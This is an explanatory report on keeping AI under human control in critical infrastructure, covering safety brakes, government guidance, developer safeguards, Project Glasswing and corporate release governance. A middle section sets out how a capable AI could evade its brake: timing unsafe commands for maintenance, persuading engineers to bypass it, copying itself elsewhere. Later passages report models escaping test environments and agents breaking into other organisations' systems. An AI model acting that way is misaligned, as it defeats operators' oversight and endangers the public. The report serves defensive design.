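That is an average, and the chance of at least one event in the first ten years is about 18 per cent. If 1,000 utilities had the same arrangement, they would have about 20 events a year in total.

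Now suppose a shared fault disables the brake in 5 per cent of demands. For example, the AI and the brake might both rely on the same water-level sensor. If it sticks at four metres, the AI keeps the pump off because the tower looks full enough, and the brake does nothing for the same reason. In the other 95 per cent of demands the brake still fails once in 100, so its overall chance of failure is:

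0.05 + (0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0595

With two demands a year, that gives 0.119 unprotected events a year, or about one every eight years. The chance of at least one in the first ten years rises to about 70 per cent.

| Arrangement | Chance that the brake fails on demand | Average time between unprotected events |
|---|---|---|
| Brake fails once in 100 demands, no shared fault | 1% | 50 years |
| Same brake, shared fault in 5% of demands | 5.95% | 8.4 years |
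| Brake ten times as reliable, shared fault still 5% | 5.1% | 9.8 years |
| Original brake, shared fault cut to 1% | 2.0% | 25 years |
| Original brake, shared fault 5%, AI issues one unsafe command a year | 5.95% | 17 years |

Making the brake ten times as reliable adds less than a year and a half to the interval, while removing most of the shared fault triples it. The utility should therefore spend first on a separate sensor, and perhaps a separate power supply and network, because a second copy of the same equipment would help less. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicates remain vulnerable to correlated faults and design errors, which are common in components that learn from data, and that using different methods or types of sensor reduces the problem. For example, a float switch would not make the mistake that two copies of an AI monitor may both make on an unusual night.

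Microsoft wanted governments to make sure that operators test their brakes regularly. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a brake fails no more than once in 100 demands, a utility would need about 300 tests in a row without a failure, which would take 25 years at one test a month. The utility would have to do most of the tests on a separate rig. Tests there could reveal a weak brake but might not reveal that the brake on the real system shares a sensor with the AI.

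### What government guidance adds

The US Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework for AI in critical infrastructure in November 2024. The framework divides responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. The department developed it with an advisory board that included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia.

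In their December 2025 principles, CISA and its partners write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. Under that advice, a language model could draft a repair schedule for pumps but shouldn't decide when to shut one down. It would also be a poor choice for the mechanism that stops an AI system.

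The agencies want operators to set thresholds in advance for returning to equipment without AI, for example if the AI's accuracy falls below a certain level. Operators should also add the AI's possible failures to their existing safety procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. They should test the AI away from the live plant first, then on realistic equipment.

They also prefer that a plant send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back in. That works well for a model that predicts when a pump will wear out. But AI that controls the pump has to send commands into the plant, so a utility that uses it this way gives up part of this protection.

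The agencies acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly concern office systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial equipment. A utility that follows all their advice may still have trouble proving that its AI is safe enough.

In April 2026, NIST announced plans for a profile, or set of recommended practices, for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure (Sheh and Stanley, 2026, *Concept Note*). The profile will address the need for systems that behave deterministically, meaning the same input always produces the same output, and that fail safely and lose performance gradually instead of all at once. One example in the note is AI that scales back in bad conditions and alerts its supervisors so that they can act. Language models usually include some randomness, so they fit the requirement for deterministic behaviour badly, while a simple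 backup controller meets it easily. The note is only a plan and a request for ideas, and no full draft appears to have followed by early December.

### What a utility can ask of its suppliers

Most utilities buy their control equipment from companies such as Siemens, Schneider Electric and ABB. CISA and its partners report that the AI built into some industrial devices may need an internet connection to work. Whether a utility can stop that AI safely therefore depends partly on what its supplier has agreed to.

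The agencies suggest that operators negotiate for suppliers to disclose what AI a product contains and where the models run. Suppliers would also tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action, much as they would report a security flaw. The agencies also suggest that operators ask whether the product can work on site without a constant connection to the supplier, specify when AI features can be on or off, and keep control of those features themselves.

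General pledges by suppliers don't settle how to stop an AI safely. In 2018, for example, Siemens and partners including Airbus and IBM launched the Charter of Trust, which committed them to cybersecurity principles. A more secure product is less likely to let an attacker in, but a utility still needs to know what its pumps will do when someone turns the AI off.

A contract could specify whether the pump holds its last setting, stops or returns to fixed rules when staff switch off the AI, and how many seconds the change takes. It could also require the supplier to support the equipment when it runs without AI. Otherwise, staff might hesitate to use the off switch for fear of losing the warranty.

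### Could a capable AI get round its brake?

In 2023, Microsoft raised the objection that AI might find a way to override the brake it was proposing, or might predict how people would respond and plan around them. It replied that outside experts from the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 and Claude and found neither capable enough to evade human oversight or become hard to shut down. Microsoft said this finding applied to the models of the day, and called for continued research and testing.

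The reply holds only while models remain that limited, and in 2026 models got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called such incidents "early warning shots" from systems that "aren't that powerful yet", according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*. Engineers now have to build a way to stop the AI that works even if the AI is capable of looking for a way around it.

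One way to stop the AI safely is to use a physical device that is too simple to hack. A float switch wired directly into a pump's power supply has no software and no network connection. It cuts the power when the water reaches a certain height, whether or not the AI anticipated this. Relief valves and fuses work on the same principle. But these devices protect only against dangers that engineers can express as a physical limit. On a power grid, a harmful plan might consist of many ordinary switching operations at different places, none of which would trip a local device. Detecting that pattern requires software that monitors the whole grid, and that software could also have flaws.

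A capable AI could also time its unsafe commands, whereas the calculation for the water utility assumed that they arrive at random. If the AI could tell when the brake was out of service for maintenance and sent unsafe commands only then, the brake would fail every time, even if it had passed all 300 tests. The AI should therefore have no access to the maintenance schedule or the brake's status, and the plant should reduce the AI's authority whenever the brake is out of service.

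Operators sometimes bypass safety devices for legitimate reasons, such as repairs, so AI might also get around the brake by persuading a busy engineer that it is faulty. The AI might even be right, since a brake with limits that are too tight will stop the plant for no reason and tempt staff to disable it. The utility can require a physical key and a second person's agreement for any bypass, and make each bypass expire automatically. It should also base any decision to bypass the brake on evidence that doesn't come from the AI.

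Finally, the AI might copy itself to other devices. Anthropic has warned that such an AI would have no central switch, according to The Straits Times. Shutting down one licensed data centre would not stop a copy running elsewhere. But the limits in the pump's controller would still apply, because they reject dangerous commands from any source.

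## What do AI companies do to keep their models from being used against critical infrastructure?

Technology companies made promises about cyberattacks well before they had AI models that could carry one out. Siemens and its partners launched the Charter of Trust in February 2018. Two months later, Microsoft and 33 other companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, promising not to help governments attack innocent civilians and businesses. CISA's Secure by Design pledge of May 2024 was more specific. Its first 68 signatories, all software makers, agreed to show measurable progress within a year towards seven goals, such as reducing default passwords and getting more customers to install security updates.

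These pledges mostly concern flaws in a company's own products, but an AI model can work as designed and still help someone break into a water utility. AI developers therefore ban such use, monitor for it, test how good their models are at it, secure the files that make up the models, and give defenders first access to their most capable models.

### Bans and monitoring

Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy explicitly named critical infrastructure, barring customers from using Claude to help destroy or disrupt systems such as power grids, water treatment plants, medical devices and air traffic control. OpenAI's October 2025 policy more broadly banned damaging or breaking into other people's systems, which covers water utilities without naming them.

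Terms of service give the developer grounds to block requests and close accounts, though they won't deter a criminal. The harder problem is that attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. A utility's engineer and a criminal might both ask a model to look for flaws in the same pump controller's software. According to Cycode, a security company that Anthropic has vetted, Anthropic's safeguards always block work with almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware. They also block some work with clear defensive uses, but Anthropic can lift that block for approved users.

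Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered approved users three levels of access. Anyone on a paid plan can apply, according to Anthropic's guide. Approval can be quick. *AppSec Santa* (2026), a security newsletter, describes a block in the morning and an approval that afternoon. Fast approval helps a hospital under attack, but a check that takes an afternoon can probably establish little more than who the applicant is.

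Developers also look for abuse among their users and publish some of what they find. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts linked to CyberAv3ngers, a group tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards that had attacked controllers at water utilities. The group had asked ChatGPT about industrial equipment, and OpenAI judged that the answers gave the group nothing it couldn't have found elsewhere.

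A year later, Anthropic reported a more serious case, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations, including banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers posed as cybersecurity defenders, and Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the targets, but a few of the break-ins had already succeeded. This kind of monitoring also covers only the developer's own service. If an attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, the developer cannot see how it is used.

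### Thresholds for dangerous skill

Developers say in their safety frameworks what they will do when a model becomes too good at hacking. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework sets two levels of hacking ability. A model reaches "high" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "critical" if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also during development for a "critical" model.

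OpenAI said on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the critical threshold, the highest, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company still planned to release Astra broadly, but would at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, a model crosses the cyber threshold if it gives attackers enough extra help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional damage. The company also runs early-warning tests with a lower threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed that spring. Anthropic's 2025 policies kept cyber capabilities under review but set no formal threshold for them. In 2026, Anthropic went further than those policies had required by holding back a model because of its hacking ability.

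OpenAI's definitions measure a model against well-defended targets, so they don't account well for small operators. A model far below either threshold could still help someone attack a rural water utility with an old controller and a password unchanged since installation.

### Protecting the weights

All these measures depend on the developer controlling the model. As ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains, a thief who stole a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its responses, could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The developer also couldn't cut off the thief's access by closing an account.

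RAND, an American research organisation, uses five levels to grade how well companies protect their model weights. Level 3 roughly means that a company can keep out organised criminals and dishonest employees, while the top two levels cover protection against state intelligence services. On 4 December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm its report. If the report is right, the companies are least protected against the attackers with the most reason to use a model against another country's power grid.

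OpenAI said that it uses several layers of protection. Anthropic said that defence against states needs more investment and cooperation with government. Both companies have been hiring from US intelligence, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). But stricter controls slow research, and each company is racing competitors that might not adopt them.

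### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not release the model to the public but gave access through *Project Glasswing* (2026) to 11 launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

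The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in some firewalls. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The maintainers fixed both before Anthropic described them.

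In the first month of Project Glasswing, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 software flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Anthropic also let partners share their findings with regulators and open-source maintainers.

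The first partners were mostly technology companies. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, with better representation of power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to ration access, but it rules out a utility that serves 5,000. Such a utility benefits only if a partner finds a flaw in software the utility uses, somebody fixes it, and the utility installs the fix.

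The exclusive period was short. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. About a week later it launched Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards. An Anthropic executive told Axios that these safeguards were deliberately cautious and could also block legitimate security work (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). By August, Anthropic was giving more defenders access to the less restricted Mythos 5.

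### What OpenAI and Google do

OpenAI also vets security researchers and organisations before giving them its strongest cyber tools. On 30 April it restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa. With Astra, it instead built the restriction into a general product, so the same model could do more for some customers than for others.

Google has done more of the finding and fixing itself. Its Big Sleep agent looks for software flaws, and its CodeMender agent writes fixes. When Google announced CodeMender in October 2025, it said the agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, each reviewed by people. That is far fewer than Glasswing's total, but the maintainers didn't have to write these fixes themselves.

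### Flaws reported and flaws fixed

Finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. Anthropic said that most of the reports were recent and that its count probably missed some fixes, but acknowledged that it was adding to an overloaded system. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches odd and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details.

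Later figures cover flaws of every severity. The June column comes from the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, and the November column comes from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

| | Mid-June 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
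| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those roughly 20 weeks, the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number still waiting for a patch tripled. Anthropic reported about 175 flaws a week, and maintainers patched about 27. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to clear the existing queue, even if no new flaws were reported.

Some reports in the queue don't need a fix, however. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an independent check, and some are false alarms. Outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

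*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that in November he counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the company's dashboard showed 629. In September, the ledger showed 202 and the dashboard 421. By either count, maintainers have fixed only a small fraction of the flaws Anthropic reported.

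In October, Anthropic began offering maintainers a free scanner that sends them findings with no human review. Of 97 serious findings tested from an early version, 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Glasswing reports were less reliable for Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl. He examined 34 of the 45 he received and found that 19 described no vulnerability, Infosecurity Magazine reports. He had to sort them himself because Anthropic no longer had the staff to do it for everyone.

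Companies that own their code can patch it much faster than open-source projects can, because an open-source fix usually depends on a volunteer. Anthropic's business customers used its Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source volunteers, and made patching one of the fund's three priorities.

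### Why small utilities and hospitals patch slowly

Suppose Mythos finds a flaw in an open-source library that the maker of a pump controller has built into its product. The library's maintainer takes two weeks to write a fix, which is Anthropic's average for serious flaws. The manufacturer takes three months to put the fix into its own software and test it. The utility waits another four months for a quiet season when it can stop the pump. The fix takes nearly eight months to reach the pump, even though nobody has been careless.

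NIST's guide to operational technology explains why installing updates takes so long. Operators often have to schedule shutdowns well in advance and test updates thoroughly first, because a bad update can stop the plant just as an attacker could. Some equipment is so old that its maker no longer updates it. Hospitals have a similar problem with medical devices, since they can't rewrite a scanner's software and must wait for the manufacturer.

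Small organisations also have few people to do the work, and many rely on outside firms, which can be slow too. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that 45 per cent of IT service management providers surveyed by the EU's cybersecurity agency took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems.

Publishing a fix can increase the risk to those who install it late, because it shows attackers where the flaw is, and they can sometimes produce a working attack within hours. Suppose a hospital always takes 90 days to patch. If attackers need 30 days to exploit a published flaw, the hospital is exposed for 60 days. If AI cuts their time to one day, it is exposed for 89.

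In an open letter on 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the companies named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes their hope of using "the defenders’ window" to repair weaknesses that have built up for years. A utility that takes eight months to complete a patching cycle couldn't finish one in a few months. It would do better to start with protections that don't depend on a patch, such as a second login step for remote access and a separate network for the pumps.

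### The government's clearinghouse

In an order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, together with CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws so that several organisations don't scan the same code. It also checks reported flaws, decides which are most urgent and helps distribute patches. Companies take part voluntarily.

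The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), Gold Eagle removes duplicate reports and sends the valid ones to the system CISA already used to connect people who find flaws with those who can fix them. Garrity counted 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, so removing duplicates should save maintainers some work.

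But Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix anything, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out. When the initiative launched, the government hadn't said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect the data. A list of serious unfixed flaws is valuable to any attacker. Nick Reese, who teaches at New York University, raised the same concern about Glasswing in IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers* (2026), calling it "a big target".

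Companies also had a legal reason to hesitate. Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted in the summer that the main legal protections for sharing such information were due to expire on 30 September. Some experts cited in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

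Another provision of the order could matter more to small operators. It directs CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including, where appropriate, the most capable AI models. A utility with three employees could use such a model to look for mistakes in its own set-up, such as a controller that anyone can reach from the internet, and correct them without waiting for a patch, though it couldn't use the model to rewrite its supplier's software.

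### The cryptography statement

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Software flaws can usually be patched, but a weakness of this kind may require everyone to change to a different encryption method. The companies told the US government before the public. They did not name the affected methods, and they are withholding how and exactly when they found the weaknesses.

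The companies described no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and which NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years early. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone else develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

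Anthropic had taken the opposite approach in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described its attacks on a proposed signature method and on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Publishing these attacks carried little risk because neither affected any system in use, and it let other researchers check the work. The December weaknesses are in methods that people use now, and publishing them could have helped attackers long before most organisations had switched to other methods.

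Secrecy is easier to justify here than with ordinary software flaws, because defenders can act without the details. They are advised to move to the new standards whichever encryption methods are weak. But a utility can't replace everything at once, and without knowing which methods are affected, it can't tell whether to start with its remote logins or its smart meters. Some field equipment has built-in encryption and may need replacing, which will take a small utility much longer than the companies have given themselves.

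Outsiders also have little way to check the companies' account. For ordinary flaws, Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone verify the details once they are released. The joint statement includes no fingerprint. The companies do have a strong incentive to be accurate, because the government has seen the findings.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). In their statement, the companies defended such research by citing cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing it won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If Goldwasser is right, secrecy protects people only until someone else finds the weaknesses, and nobody knows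 when that will happen.

### Does restricted access help?

The case for restricting a model like Mythos is that defenders can fix flaws before attackers get an equally good tool for finding them. Ed Skoudis, president of the SANS Technology Institute, told IT Brew this was a chance to "drain the swamp". The advantage doesn't last long. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and by September OpenAI had said that Astra exceeded the highest cyber threshold OpenAI had set.

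How much defenders gain in that time depends most on the slowest steps. Suppose those with early access find 80 per cent of the flaws that attackers will later find, software makers fix half of these, and utilities install half of the fixes in time. Utilities would then be protected against 20 per cent of the flaws (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). Finding every flaw would raise that share to only 25 per cent, while installing every available fix would raise it to 40 per cent.

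Restricting access also gives two companies a great deal of power over who is protected. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. By then the company had admitted more than 200, while the United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because a water utility gains more from a supplier with access than from access of its own. But suppliers outside the programme also have customers to protect, and Anthropic itself thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools.

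Wider access would reach those suppliers, but also criminals who pass the checks or get round the safeguards. An attacker needs only one flaw that a utility hasn't patched, so the same model may help attackers sooner than it helps the utility. Staged access is therefore a reasonable compromise, provided developers put as much effort into getting flaws fixed as into finding them. They could send a tested repair with each report and pay people to review it. They could also give early access to makers of pump controllers and medical devices, because one repaired product can protect thousands of sites that will never have access to the model.

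## How does a company turn a principle into an internal process?

When a developer holds back a model because of its hacking ability, someone at the company made that decision, usually under rules written earlier. Likewise, a promise that people will stay in control affects a product only if the company has told its engineers what to build, how to test it and who can stop the release. Microsoft has published much of its process, so readers can trace this principle from the top of the company to the bottom.

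### From a principle to an engineering rule

Microsoft treats human control as part of accountability, one of its six AI principles from 2018. The next year it set up an Office of Responsible AI and wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard. The Standard breaks each principle into goals and each goal into requirements. In the second version (Microsoft, 2022), the goal "Human oversight and control" applies to every AI system the company makes.

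Suppose a Microsoft team is building a tool that recommends pump settings to the operator of a water utility. Under this goal, the team would have to:

1. Name the people who will operate, oversee and control the tool, and write down what each is responsible for.
2. Work out what those people need, on their screens and in their training, to interpret the tool, override or interrupt it, and avoid relying on it too much.
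3. Build those features or, if another company designs the screens, give that company guidance.
4. Choose a way to test whether each person can do their part in realistic conditions.
5. Set the results that the tool should achieve before release.
6. Run the tests on a version close to the finished product and record the results.
7. If the results fall short, draw up a plan with the tool's reviewers for managing the gap until the team can close it.

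The best thing about these rules is that Microsoft tests the people as well as the software. But each team sets its own pass mark. One might require nine operators in ten to stop a dangerous recommendation within a minute, and another only six in ten. A failed test also doesn't necessarily delay the product, because the last requirement is to have a plan, with no mention of postponing the release. If seven operators in ten passed and the target was nine, the team might add a warning, promise a better alarm in the next version and release the tool anyway.

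In July 2023, two months after asking governments to require safety brakes, Microsoft (2023) promised to put them in any system it builds that uses a highly capable model to control critical infrastructure. It said the brakes would keep these systems "within human control at all times". The company also promised to write a safety plan before it starts training a highly capable model. The promise about brakes covers only systems that Microsoft builds, so a utility that made its own pump controller with a model rented from Microsoft would have to provide the brakes itself.

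Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes separate chapters for AI the company develops and for other companies' AI it uses. Some requirements apply to all products of a given type, and others only in particular situations, such as when a product includes an agent. Staff answer a few factual questions about a product, and software then selects its requirements. This is quick, but a team that described its agent as a simple assistant could be given too few requirements. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to catch such mistakes.

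### Sensitive uses

Staff must report a project for closer review by the Office of Responsible AI if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The reviewers work with the project team and can impose requirements beyond those in the Standard. For the most serious or unusual cases, they also consult a panel of experts from across the company.

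The three criteria concern harm to people. They would clearly cover a water-treatment tool that could poison a town. It is less clear that they would cover a tool that could cut power to an industrial district, even though the losses could be enormous. Microsoft is now adding legal categories of high-risk AI, including essential infrastructure, to its internal definitions, which should make such cases clearer.

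In its 2023 blueprint, Microsoft reported just over 600 of these reviews since July 2019. By June 2026 the total had passed 1,900. The middle row below is the total minus the figures Microsoft gives for the other two periods.

| Period | Sensitive-use reviews | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to May 2023 | About 600 | 13 |
| June 2023 to June 2025 | About 850 | 34 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | About 450 | 38 |

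More than 30 per cent of the latest year's cases involved agents or other autonomous features. The totals count projects submitted, so they don't show how often reviewers changed or refused one. Microsoft has described one case in which it refused a Californian police department's request for real-time facial recognition in officers' body cameras and dashboard cameras because it judged the use premature.

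The review of Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers, is a more typical case. Microsoft's testers tried to trick it, for example by hiding instructions in content it would read. The finished product can access only what its user can already access, and it asks for approval before it sends or changes anything. Microsoft released it to early users in March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

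The approval rule does not apply to actions that the user already permitted in the original request. A manager who writes "reply to everyone who is waiting for an answer" may therefore have approved forty emails without reading any of them. Microsoft reports that Cowork resisted attacks better in its tests but gives no figures.

### Monitoring and records

After release, the company has to notice failures that its tests missed and be able to reconstruct them. For example, outside researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving any trace in the central log that records what users and administrators do, but a separate logging system had captured the activity. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs, found no confirmed case of anyone exploiting the gap, and fixed it.

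An administrator who checked only the central log would have seen nothing wrong. A missing entry looks just like an action that never happened, so a company needs to compare the log with a second, independent record to find this kind of fault.

### Who decides to release a frontier model

Developers have extra rules for their most capable models. Anthropic's main document is the Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and comes out every three to six months. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, its experts draft the report and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

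Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the decision afterwards, along with the report and the staff's criticisms. The trust's members are meant to have no financial interest in the company. According to *Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company planned in 2023 for the trust to elect a majority of the board within four years.

The board and the trust must approve the Risk Report themselves in one situation, when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little danger because competitors' models are already about as risky. A stronger check makes sense here because every developer could make the same argument about the others. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the reports also let Anthropic signal that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high, even if it decides to continue.

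At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews safeguards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new laws in California and the European Union. Staff must now write down why a model's remaining risk is acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning. For example, they might accept a model's hacking skill because outsiders can't get round its safeguards. If somebody later found a way round them, the company would know it had to decide again.

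The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework calls for a safety case, a written argument that a model's risks are acceptably low. A corporate governance body has to find the safety case adequate before general release. The framework names several internal councils that can approve the company's response when a model nears a dangerous threshold.

| Developer | Who prepares the evidence? | Who can object? | Who decides? | What does the board see? |
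|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts | Staff and usually some outside experts, who comment on the draft | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The decision, report and comments, normally afterwards |
| OpenAI | Internal evaluators, with some outside testing | Safety Advisory Group, through its recommendation | Management | A committee oversees the decisions |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | The governance body that reviews it | The same governance body | The framework gives the board no specific role |
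| Microsoft | Internal evaluators, with some outside testing | Any employee, through reporting channels | Executive officers or their delegates | General oversight of the framework |

None of the four routinely gives a veto to anyone outside the company's management. Internal critics can still make a bad decision uncomfortable. Anthropic shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and its *Voluntary Commitments* lists an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the scaling policy. The board gets a quarterly summary of the reports made through this channel. At least one board member must be able to receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

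Microsoft (2023) described a joint board with OpenAI that, from 2021, reviewed frontier models, including GPT-4, before release. The board included people who hadn't built the models, though both companies expected to make money from them.

In February 2026, Microsoft had not fully turned the principle of human control into an internal process for its own frontier models. It had thresholds for how much help a model could give with weapons or hacking before the model needed further review, but none for loss of control. It was still researching how to test for that risk and how much of it to accept. Microsoft promises to pause development if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, but without a threshold, managers must judge case by case whether a model has become too hard to control.

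### The three-lines model

Large companies usually organise their internal checks according to the three-lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published the current version in 2020. At a bank, the first line is the loan officers, who are responsible for lending sensibly. The second line is the credit-risk department, which sets limits and challenges loans that look too risky. Internal auditors, the third line, check independently whether the loan officers and the risk department are doing their jobs. The board oversees all three lines, and external auditors provide a further check from outside the company.

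The White House accord's four layers fit this model fairly well:

| Role | At Microsoft | In the White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| First line: do the work and manage its risks | Product teams | Internal controls |
| Second line: set rules and challenge decisions | Office of Responsible AI | No clear equivalent |
| Third line: check independently | Internal audit | Internal team |
| Outside check | External evaluators and certifiers | External auditor or evaluator |
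| Board | Environmental, Social and Public Policy Committee | Independent board committee |

The internal team is the hardest to place. It checks the controls, as an auditor would, but it also makes sure that the company fixes any problems. Auditors normally leave that to managers, because an auditor who directs a repair will later have to judge their own work. The accord also mentions internal auditors who report to the board committee, so the team probably belongs in the third line.

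If so, the accord gives nobody the job of challenging a release before it happens. Even with an excellent audit, a company might not learn until March that it should not have released a model in January. It could avoid this by splitting the team into one group that reviews releases in advance and another that audits the reviewers.

### When companies stopped

OpenAI has had several occasions to slow or pause its work. One came in the summer of 2026, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and other organisations' systems. OpenAI fairly quickly restored a limited way for its research models to run code, then checked each research project separately before letting it resume. Some projects had to change first, and the company now requires stronger isolation for any project that runs code written by a model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach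 ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, in August the company had no date for restarting its largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

That month OpenAI also said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had "Critical" hacking ability, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a member of Congress. OpenAI had said in May that it sometimes treats a threshold as crossed when it can't rule this out. It did so with Astra, tightening security before it had proof, and TechSpot reports that it slowed the model's release. This is the right approach, because if a company waits for proof that a model is dangerous, the model stays under weaker controls in the meantime.

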